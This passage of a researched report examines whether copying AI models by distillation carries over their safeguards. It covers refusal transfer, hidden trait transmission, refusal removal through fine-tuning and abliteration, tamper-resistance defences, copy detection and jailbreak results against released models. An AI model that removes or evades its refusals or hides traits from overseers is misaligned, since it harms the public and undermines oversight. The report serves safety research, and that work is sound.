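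The three routes also overlap. DeepScaleR, one of the models in the reinforcement learning group, started out as an R1 copy. The s1.1 models were no more prone to stereotypes than the ordinary ones under neutral instructions, but they refused to answer about three quarters of a set of questions about the news and most of the harmless ethical questions. That looks more like general damage than a specific loss of safety. The study is weak evidence about copying in particular, but it gives good reason to test reasoning models separately for safety, however they learned to reason.

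### Right answers with worse explanations

A copy can also lose some of its caution while still answering the same questions. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used explanations written by DeepSeek's chat model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge when a question about demographic groups calls for treating the groups differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may favor a Catholic when hiring a director of religious education, but an employer hiring a software engineer should ignore ethnicity. Before this training, Llama was poor at making these judgments and often avoided giving a definite answer.

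Llama's judgements became much more accurate, but in 435 of 1,624 test cases (26.8%) its explanation was more harmful than before. In one example, it correctly decided that the diocese could prefer Catholics, then added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. DeepSeek's own explanations had similar problems for only 2.0% of prompts, so Llama can't have copied most of them from DeepSeek. Llama seems to have learned DeepSeek's conclusions but not its restraint in explaining them, which would make sense if rules are harder to infer from answers than skills are.

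About two thirds of these cases counted as severe, mainly because Llama stopped pointing out harmful assumptions. None received the worst grade, which covers content such as slurs and threats. DeepSeek's model was also the judge. In a validation sample, human annotators disagreed with about 15% of the cases it flagged.

Pan and colleagues repaired most of the damage by asking DeepSeek for safer explanations of the flagged cases and training Llama a little more on those. This cut the number of cases from 435 to 119 without reducing accuracy, and all the training took about four hours on one graphics processor. Giving DeepSeek stricter instructions from the start worked less well. It reduced the cases to 182, but Llama's accuracy on questions where groups deserve equal treatment fell from 71.6% to 59.6%. A copier has to check for this kind of harm to fix it, because measuring accuracy alone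 will not reveal it.

### Hidden traits in harmless data

The experiments so far suggest that harmless answers carry a model's skills to a copy better than its character, but *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues, reports one exception. The researchers gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, though reading the numbers would not have revealed the trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which reports that broadly misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way.

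Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass on a love of owls through lists of numbers, but only when the original and the copy shared a base model. A habit of refusing might pass through programming answers in the same way. Nature Asia's summary of the paper gives the example of GPT-4.1 teaching GPT-4.1, and notes that the traits were simple and the mechanism is still unclear. Alibaba trains its own Qwen models and Moonshot its own Kimi models, so they don't share a base model with Claude and would be unlikely to pick up its refusals this way.

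König and colleagues tested the effect on refusals. They weakened the refusals of their two chat models to different degrees and had each weakened version answer the same harmless prompts as in the control. They then trained intact copies of the same model on those answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful prompts got an unsafe answer. It omits the mildest setting, which barely changed either original.

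| Weakening of the original | Llama original | Llama copy | Qwen original | Qwen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

They express the transfer as the copy's extra unsafe answers divided by the original's extra unsafe answers. For Qwen at the strongest setting, this is

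$$\frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} \approx 0.61$$

so the copy took on about 61% of the original's deterioration without seeing a single harmful prompt. Llama's copy took on 32% at the same setting. It hardly changed at all until the original had almost stopped refusing, while Qwen's copy got steadily worse. With only two models, there is no telling which pattern is more typical.

Some of the damage may have come from training on slightly odd text. Llama's output was garbled in 19% of cases at the strongest setting, and König and colleagues did not test the effect of disturbing a model in a random way unrelated to refusals. They also tested only whether weakness passes from the original to the copy. An intact original might pass its refusals to a copy that lacks them, but the experiment doesn't show that, because every copy started with its own refusals.

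These results matter most to people who copy one model into another from the same family. Someone who trains an ordinary Qwen model on answers from a Qwen model whose refusals have been removed could end up with a less safe model, however carefully they screen the answers. A company that distils its flagship into a smaller model with the same base has the same reason to check the flagship's character first.

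### Anthropic's two claims

In February, Anthropic thought copies were unlikely to keep its safeguards. By September, it said without qualification that the safeguards don't transfer. It published no figures either time.

External safeguards, by definition, do not survive copying. It is plausible that trained refusals don't either, at least when the original and the copy have different base models and the copier asks the original only harmless questions. The experiments are consistent with this, but none of them copied a strongly guarded commercial model and then compared the copy's refusals with those of its base model. Anthropic could run such a test more easily than anyone, because it has already trained copies of Opus to measure how well they program.

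A copy can still have safeguards. It starts with whatever refusals its base model had, and in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment, Qwen kept essentially all of them when the training text was plain. A commercial developer can also add safety training after copying, which none of these experiments included. Determining whether the accused companies did so would require examining their released models.

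Anthropic also claims in its September report that copying can help a model achieve dangerous capabilities, including in biology and hacking, even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. The best published support comes from Kaunismaa and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, who used permitted answers to recover about 40% of a capability gap in a hazardous field. If both claims are right, a copy of a well-guarded model combines part of the original's dangerous ability with the base model's weaker refusals, or what is left of them.

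That is a real harm of copying, but it hardly changes an attacker's reasons for doing it. The earlier comparison of an attacker's options multiplied a model's score by the share of harmful requests it answers, and assumed that an unaltered copy answers 50%, the same as its base model. The experiments suggest that the copy's share is usually higher. Adding 15 points, roughly the average rise that Budathoki and colleagues found with chat markers, gives the copy 70 × 65%, or 45.5, which is still below the 57 for a downloadable model without refusals. Adding 40 points, as in the medical study, gives it 63. That is higher than 57 only because the copy is more capable, since it would still answer 90% of harmful requests, compared with 95% for the downloadable model.

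## What an owner can change in a copy

The 95% compliance rate for a model with its refusals removed was an assumption. Researchers have measured the rates an owner can achieve, and the best are close to 95%, though results vary with the model and the method. All of the methods require having the weights, but it doesn't matter whether the owner got them by copying Claude or by downloading a file.

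### What holding the weights changes

Customers have to go back to the developer for each answer, so the developer can apply external safeguards and fix a weakness for everyone at once. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can get answers without going through the developer.

| Protection | Where it is | When someone else holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that check prompts and answers | The developer's servers | Gone at once |
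| Monitoring and bans | The developer's servers | Gone at once, since there is no account |
| Forced updates and withdrawal | The developer's servers | Gone at once, since the owner can keep an old version forever |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Remain until the owner weakens them |
| Absence of dangerous knowledge | The weights | Remains until the owner supplies the knowledge |

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) encountered this difference when it compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with closed American models. To measure the American models' full capabilities, CAISI tested them with their system-level safeguards disabled. The public can't use those versions, but anyone who holds a model's weights starts without such safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos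 5* (2026) that nobody can recall a model after its release.

An owner can also test a model in private. Someone looking for a weakness in Claude leaves a record of every failed attempt and risks a ban. With a copy on their own computer, they can try as often as they like. If a model has a 1 in 50 chance of helping with a request on each independent attempt, the chance of getting help at least once in 100 attempts is about 87%.

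However, having the weights doesn't guarantee being able to use them. Kimi K3, for example, is far too large for a home computer. Most people who want to run a model that size have to rent computers from a hosting company, which could also monitor and ban them.

An attacker could also test jailbreaks privately on a copy before using them on the original. Some jailbreaks work on more than one model, but it is unclear how often those that work on an extracted copy would work on the original. The copy may refuse different requests, and an attack that works on both models would still have to get past the original's classifiers and account monitoring. None of the extraction campaigns described earlier is known to have served this purpose.

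### Removing the refusals

An owner can weaken a model's refusals by training it further on examples of compliance. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of further training, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scored each answer to a harmful prompt from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Under the most effective tampering, every model averaged above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 0.86 to 0.90. Since a refusal scores 0, a model that averaged 0.90 refused at most 10% of the prompts. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were no harder to alter.

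These figures cover only tampering that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the most harmful-looking version of one Qwen model scored 18% on the exam, down from 59% before tampering, so it would agree to any request but give little useful help.

An owner can also weaken the direction in a model's activations that controls most of its refusals, which is how people make the "abliterated" models mentioned earlier. This can leave the rest of the model largely intact. In the experiment by König and colleagues, even the most heavily edited Qwen model never produced garbled text.

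*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested whether newer models resist such editing better than older ones. The main comparison covered an older and a newer model from each of four families. Young edited every model with four automated methods and gave it 972 harmful prompts, and an automatic judge counted the refusals. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Before editing | After the most effective edit | After the least effective edit |
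|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (newer) | 89.9% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 26.6% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B (newer) | 89.3% | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | 33.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (newer) | 84.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 3.7% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (newer) | 73.6% | 4.0% | 28.5% |

An owner can try several methods and keep the best result, so the third column matters most. By that measure, the newer Qwen and OLMo models kept more of their refusals than their predecessors, the two Mistral models hardly differed, and the newer Gemma lost nearly all of its refusals. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the refusal rate typically varied by about nine points from run to run when Young repeated edits on two smaller models.

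The results also reflect a fixed amount of effort, which a determined owner could exceed. For example, one of Young's methods left Qwen3.8-27B refusing 40.4% of the prompts, but someone else's published version, made with the same method, refused only 26.4%. Young selected only edits that barely changed a model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, but this did not limit how much ability the model could lose.

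Removing refusals also doesn't teach a model anything. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. A model that is too weak for an attacker's task will still be too weak after its refusals are removed.

A copier who trains a model from an early stage can avoid all this work by never teaching it to refuse. Mistral-7B-Instruct gives some idea of the result. Before any tampering, it scored 0.64 on Hossain and colleagues' harmfulness scale, though its safety training is undocumented, so nobody outside Mistral can say what the company left out. The pretrained version scored only 0.31, probably because it was bad at following any instructions. A copier who wants a useful model therefore has to keep the instruction training and leave out only the refusals.

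Leaving refusals out shouldn't reduce a model's ability, since there is nothing to remove afterwards. Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least an example of a very capable model that refuses little. Moonshot released it in October 2026 and published the weights in November. AISI tested its hacking on simulated corporate networks, and it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers "did not need to jailbreak or modify it" (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Each successful attack cost about 42 dollars. Moonshot may have chosen not to train the model to refuse such tasks, or its safety training may have failed to cover them.

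### The same changes work on any open-weight model

None of these methods depends on where the weights came from. Young and Hossain and colleagues ran their tests on models that anyone can download.

If investigators found a copy of Claude with its refusals removed, they would know that its owner wanted a model that doesn't refuse. They wouldn't know whether that was why the owner copied Claude, because the owner could have made the same changes to a model that is free to download. To explain the copying, they would need to find something that Claude offered and the free model didn't, and the obvious candidate is greater ability.

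### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers are trying to make refusals harder to remove. Developers of open models have to build such protection into the weights before release, because they cannot control what owners do afterwards.

The results look impressive when researchers test their own defences. Young describes one that trains a model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is suppressed. On a Llama model, it cut that attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Another defence cut the success rate from 88.7% to 18% by planting decoy directions that mislead the editing software. A third leaves the refusals removable but trains the model to give false answers to most dangerous questions.

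These protections tend to do much worse against an attack they were not designed for. Young cites a test that used editing to attack models defended against harmful further training. Editing succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% on an undefended model. *TamperBench* included five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened, and suitable tampering defeated all of them. The most effective hardening reduced the worst harmfulness score by only 0.12, and it damaged the model badly. Even before tampering, the hardened model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary one scored about 45%. Some of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

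Hossain and colleagues also built 21 protected models using seven published defences, and none withstood the full range of attacks while remaining useful. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack. After such an attack, one defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, so it might stop an owner who makes little effort.

They also cite a review which found that inventors of such defences often report them lasting thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but that the best last only several hundred when other researchers test them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similarly negative conclusion. Inventors probably test the attacks they had in mind when designing the defence, while an owner can try any attack.

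Even a perfect defence of this kind wouldn't help a developer whose model has been extracted. If Anthropic made Claude's refusals impossible to remove, a copier could still train a Qwen model on Claude's answers, and that copy's refusals would be as easy to remove as any other Qwen model's.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more promising approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology but showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

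The filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining could withstand. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid those later defences but did not weaken the effect of the filtering.

An owner can remove a model's refusals more easily than add knowledge the model lacks. A model that refuses a question often still knows the answer, and a small change to the weights is enough to make it give that answer. If the model never learned the answer, the owner has to find the right material and teach it to the model, and somebody who can do that needs the model's help less.

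Filtering has a large gap, however. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. They point out that a person who can find such passages could read them without a model, but the gap may still matter because a model can explain a passage that its reader doesn't understand. Adding a defence that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous material helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

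The durability result also has two limitations. The hostile training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which a well-funded group could easily exceed. The test questions measured only factual knowledge, which is not enough by itself to make a weapon.

Removing material late in training helps a developer much less when the unwanted ability is a skill than when it is a set of facts. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), its hacking ability grew steadily during this training, though Moonshot had not intended that. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both before the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

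Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of how well a model can exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

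Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The small reduction is not surprising, because much of hacking is programming and Moonshot wanted its model to program well. K3.1 Pro also inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The cuts may not hinder attackers much anyway, because attackers can download a DeepSeek model that, by Moonshot's own figures, is slightly better at hacking.

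Moonshot says it threw out the material because it did not want an open model to advance what AI can do in hacking. The decision is also some evidence of its motives, since a company that wanted a dangerous model would be unlikely to put resources into making one less dangerous. The discarded material resembles what Zhipu had worked hard to extract.

Extraction could become a way around data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with scientific text, but a stronger model's worked answers might teach it faster. Kaunismaa and colleagues recovered part of a dangerous ability from harmless answers alone. If developers of open models filtered their data thoroughly, people who wanted a dangerous ability would have more reason to extract it from a closed model.

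## Tests of released models accused of being copies

The accused developers publish their models' weights or sell access to the models, so outsiders can examine them without relying on the accusers. These outsiders can look for traces of the original model and measure which requests the released model refuses.

### Models that give the wrong name

A model that says it is another developer's model looks like a copy. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes a test based on this idea, using prompts designed to make a model contradict its official identity. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers.

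A model may call itself ChatGPT for an innocent reason. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online, and a model trained on web pages may learn from them that an AI assistant is usually called ChatGPT. A model's successor can also inherit the confusion. DeepSeek's R1 scored about the same as V3, probably because DeepSeek built it on V3 and did little further training on its identity.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) compares six models that misnamed themselves with the models they claimed to be. The outputs differed significantly, so none of the six was just another company's model under a new name. But a model trained to copy another can still write differently from it. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), a classifier could tell a Qwen model's text from GPT-4o's 97.4% of the time. After the Qwen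 model had trained on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts, the classifier was still right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The right name proves little either, since a careful copier can delete every mention of Claude from the harvested answers.

### Similarity of style

A model's writing style is harder to remove than its name. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 developers. They asked five leading models to name the source of each text. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35.1% of the rest.

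Many of the mistakes follow a pattern. The three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, MiniMax M3 and xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has testified that it "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

Detectors may also attribute a text to a familiar developer when they don't recognise it. Fable's knowledge ends in June 2026, a month before K3 came out, so it had little chance to learn K3's style. It correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by K2.6 to Moonshot. The other two detectors attributed to Claude most texts by even the much older Kimi K2.

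Desai and colleagues looked at the reasons the detectors gave. For most open models mistaken for Claude, the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests they were guessing. K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors noticed the same dry wit in their texts as in Claude's, and some also noticed Claude's way of ending a piece or spacing its dashes. The detectors found these traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts.

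Web text can't easily explain why Kimi and Qwen differ, with one reading like Claude and the other like GPT. Developers draw on much the same web, so a growing amount of Claude's writing online should have pushed both models in the same direction. The developers' choice of training data is a more likely reason. They could have obtained that data without collecting it from Claude themselves, either by buying transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did, or by training on another open model that had learned from Claude.

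The matches also fit the accusations only loosely. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba and MiniMax both queried Claude heavily, yet their models write like GPT. The companies may have copied GPT as well, as the American agencies allege. But Alibaba mainly wanted traces of software engineering, which might have little effect on how a model writes a short story, so a test of prose could miss the copying that matters most commercially.

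### Statistical tests and their error rates

Training on an answer makes a model assign a higher probability to that answer and to others like it. If outsiders can see the suspect model's probabilities, they can test for this directly. High probabilities alone are misleading, because some models write text that any model finds easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, therefore measure the change since an earlier version of the suspect. For text $y$ from a possible original, the score is

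$$s(y) = \ell_{\text{earlier}}(y) - \ell_{\text{suspect}}(y)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's average loss per token, which is lower when the model finds the text more probable. Suppose the loss on Claude's text falls from 1.20 to 1.00 between two versions, while the loss on GPT's text falls from 1.15 to 1.05. Claude then scores 0.20 and GPT 0.10, so Claude is the more likely original. The test reports copying only if the leading candidate's margin over the runner-up, here 0.10, is above a threshold set with models whose history is known.

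Rawat and colleagues tried this on 19 copies they had made themselves. Given four candidates, the method picked the right original every time. It was harder to tell whether the original was among the candidates at all. The test detected 13 of the 19 copies and missed nearly all of those made from a Llama model that writes no reasoning trace. When the researchers removed the true original from the candidates, the test produced no false accusations in 19 tries, though with so few tries the true rate could be as high as 17%. When they set the threshold using only copies of other originals, the test produced 5 false accusations in 19 tries.

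The method did better on seven released models known to have learned from DeepSeek's R1. It ranked R1 first among ten candidate sources for all seven, and the stricter test confirmed six, with no false accusations.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models of disputed origin. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, R1 ranked well ahead of every other candidate source. R1 was released between the preview and final versions of QwQ-32B, so the dates fit. If Alibaba did use R1, it did not need fraudulent accounts, because R1 is open-weight.

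For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the preview of QwQ ranked near the top. In a further test for o1's habit of using unusual characters, R1 showed a much larger effect than four small models deliberately trained on o1's answers. However, R1's effect was measured against an old, much smaller DeepSeek model, so it may reflect a lot besides copying. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of copying and also gave money to the project.

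The method's result for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, is a good reason for caution. R1 and the preview of QwQ ranked highest as possible originals of gpt-oss, which, taken at face value, would mean that OpenAI had copied Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss, so they used GPT-2 XL, a far older model, and they consider the result highly uncertain. They also suggest that R1, QwQ and gpt-oss may all have learned from o1, directly or through one another.

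The main obstacle to testing the accusations of 2026 is that Anthropic and OpenAI hide the reasoning of Claude and GPT. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method never identified R1. Anthropic could run the test itself, with Kimi K2.6 as the earlier version, because it has Claude's full traces and anyone can download K3. But if K2.6 had also learned from Claude, the test would show a smaller difference between K2.6 and K3.

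Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, train one group of models on the original's traces and another on ordinary reference answers, then check which group the suspect resembles. The test identified every copy at a 2% significance level when the suspects were small Llama models. Testing K3 this way would require training many comparable models, which would be very expensive.

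Testing a model against many possible originals also makes a false match more likely. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match and the comparisons are independent, testing 50 candidates gives at least one false match about 40% of the time. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) shows false accusations building up in this way when a single match is enough to flag a model. Simpler comparisons of answers can fail even with one candidate. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark of extraction attacks, a method that compares models' answers to fixed test questions did not consistently rank copies above unrelated models.

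### Watermarks that survive in a copy

A developer can prepare evidence by watermarking its model's answers. In a simple scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but a copy trained on many such answers may learn the same preference.

Suppose an innocent model picks the favoured half 50% of the time, and a suspect picks it 52% of the time over 10,000 independent tokens. The standard error is half a percentage point, so the difference is four standard errors. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. The suspect could still be innocent, because customers may post watermarked answers online and other developers may train on them. An investigator should therefore run the same test on models that draw on the same web but are not suspected of copying.

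Laboratory results are mixed. *TextSeal* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on reasoning traces from 5,000 mathematics problems and clearly detected all three watermarks it tested in the copy. Liu and colleagues tested three other methods on copies trained on 1,000 answers. One often left no signal, and another sometimes gave a weaker signal in copies trained on watermarked answers than in copies trained on ordinary ones. The amount of text may explain part of the difference, since long traces give a copy many more chances to learn the watermark.

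Copiers can also rewrite the answers before training. For one of Liu and colleagues' watermarks, paraphrasing weakened the signal and reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1%. Translating the answers into French and back weakened the signal further, but accuracy fell to 48.6%. *Watermark Basins* (2026) lists rewriting and further training among the things that weaken such evidence. Commercial developers do a lot of further training anyway, not necessarily to hide anything.

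All three studies used models that the researchers ran themselves, so they show what watermarks could prove about Kimi or Qwen. None tested a model accused of copying Claude. A developer can use this method only if it was already watermarking its answers when the copier collected them.

### What the released models refuse

DeepSeek has the worst record in safety tests. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts, and it blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

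CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek's own service might have applied extra filters. Public weights alone probably don't explain why DeepSeek's models were easier to hack, because the four American models CAISI tested included gpt-oss, whose weights are also public.

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's API (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). It refused every harmful request they made directly, but their three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One of the attacks was already public and had worked on the previous model. DeepSeek evidently trains its models to refuse, but it had not fixed this known weakness.

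Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had mixed results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits with tools. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones.

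CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any classifiers, while GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals. This is the right comparison for a user choosing between them, but it can't show how much of the gap is due to trained refusals, the only safeguard that copying could damage or fail to transfer.

Safeguards also barely interfered with British hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* V4-Pro occasionally refused, but complied when the request was repeated a few times. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) states that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The American models ran without their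 external safeguards, so this test isn't a fair comparison of refusals.

### Accused and unaccused models side by side

The available tests don't show a clear pattern of accused developers' models doing worse than other open-weight models. That pattern should appear if copying were the main cause of weak safeguards.

In the pilot study published by the Combating Terrorism Center, testers sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism, asking each question once and using no jailbreaks. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax close behind. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of one of the largest extraction campaigns. If the accusation is true, a company can copy on that scale and still release a model that refuses well, at least when users ask directly.

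The cloud company Ubicloud compared Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude and Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from Nvidia. On five well-known safety tests, Kimi averaged 93.8 and Nemotron 93.6, both within 1.4 points of Claude. DeepSeek averaged 78.9. Ubicloud is a vendor, and it warns buyers not to rely on these tests alone. Still, the models from the two accused developers scored 14.9 points apart, compared with 0.2 points between Kimi and Nemotron.

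*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models, which succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model. The study attributes much of this variation to developers' priorities and describes both Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 as focused on capability. A company accused of copying can therefore have the same priorities as one that isn't.

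Even GLM-5.2's tendency to refuse openly malicious questions but help with the underlying task resembles behavior seen in other models. In the terrorism study, changing only the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance across the 27 models from 17% to 42%.

### Why weak safeguards don't reveal a motive

A released model might refuse too little for several reasons, and each requires a different comparison to test it.

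| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weakened the refusals or failed to transfer them | Refusals decline when copied answers enter the training | Train the same base model with and without the copied answers, then give both versions the same safety training |
| The developer spends little on safety | Unaccused developers with similar budgets release equally weak models | Compare accused and unaccused developers of similar size |
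| The developer chose to release the weights | The developer's own service blocks more than the downloaded model does | Test the same model both ways, and test American models without external safeguards |
| The developer wants a model without restrictions | It deliberately removes refusals and adds none of its own | Examine the training data and the instructions given to staff |

The first comparison would show the effect of copying, but only the developer could run it properly. Laboratory copies are a poor substitute because they lack the later training that a commercial model gets. Outsiders could run most of the second and third comparisons now.

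None of these three would establish motive. If copying turned out to halve a model's refusals, the developer might have wanted that, accepted it to get a better model, or failed to notice. Telling these explanations apart would require the evidence in the last row, such as a decision to delete refusals that staff had no commercial reason to remove.

Public evidence counts against the idea that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot want models without any restrictions. DeepSeek and Zhipu have trained their models to refuse direct requests for harm, although these refusals are easy to get around. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it.

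These companies also add political restrictions. When CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. In English, it agreed with 7%. Some of this could come from training on Chinese text such as party newspapers, which models tend to repeat. But if Anthropic's account is right, DeepSeek deliberately asked Claude for censorship-safe answers.

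A model's political restrictions are weaker evidence of how its developer wants it to handle dangerous requests. A company could want a model that avoids criticising the party but helps with hacking, and GLM-5.2 comes fairly close to that description. Security customers would also pay for such a model, so this combination doesn't show whether the company had a commercial motive or wanted to escape particular American safeguards.

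## How people who want models without safeguards get them

Criminals have a stronger reason than any AI company to avoid safeguards. If they often extracted models for that reason, researchers who track criminals should have seen it. Those researchers have mostly seen people trick commercial models into helping, alter models that anyone can download, or use somebody else's account.

### Criminal chatbots in 2023

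*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of chatbots for criminals. The researchers searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, dating from November 2022 to October 2023, and found 14 services that offered to write malware, phishing emails or scam websites. They also found 198 free chatbots with similar abilities on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can set up a chatbot on top of an existing model. The table shows which models the paid services used, but covers only the seven whose model the researchers could identify.

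| Model | Free chatbots | Paid services |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 180 | 3 |
| OpenAI's older Davinci models | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 16 | 0 |
| Open-weight models | 2 | 1 |

Only three of these 205 chatbots used an open-weight model. Most of the others relied on jailbreak prompts. The Davinci models refused so few requests that Lin and colleagues classed them as uncensored, and at least two services used them without a jailbreak.

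OpenAI retired the Davinci models in January 2024, and all three services that used them stopped working. A seller with a private copy could have kept operating, so these three evidently had not made one.

WormGPT, the best known of the services, took in about $28,000 in two months. That is less than a third of the $100,000 that a large extraction cost in the earlier example, though a narrow copy would be much cheaper. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT but never received access to either, and other buyers called FraudGPT a scam. Zhao and colleagues' survey linked both chatbots to cheap extraction, but WormGPT's sellers claimed to run it on GPT-J-6B, a model that anyone could download.

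### Altered open-weight models

Altered open-weight models have since become very common. A follow-up study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), counted 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, using data up to March 2025. That total overstates how many models had their safeguards separately removed, because about three quarters were compressed versions of other models and some, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, never had safeguards.

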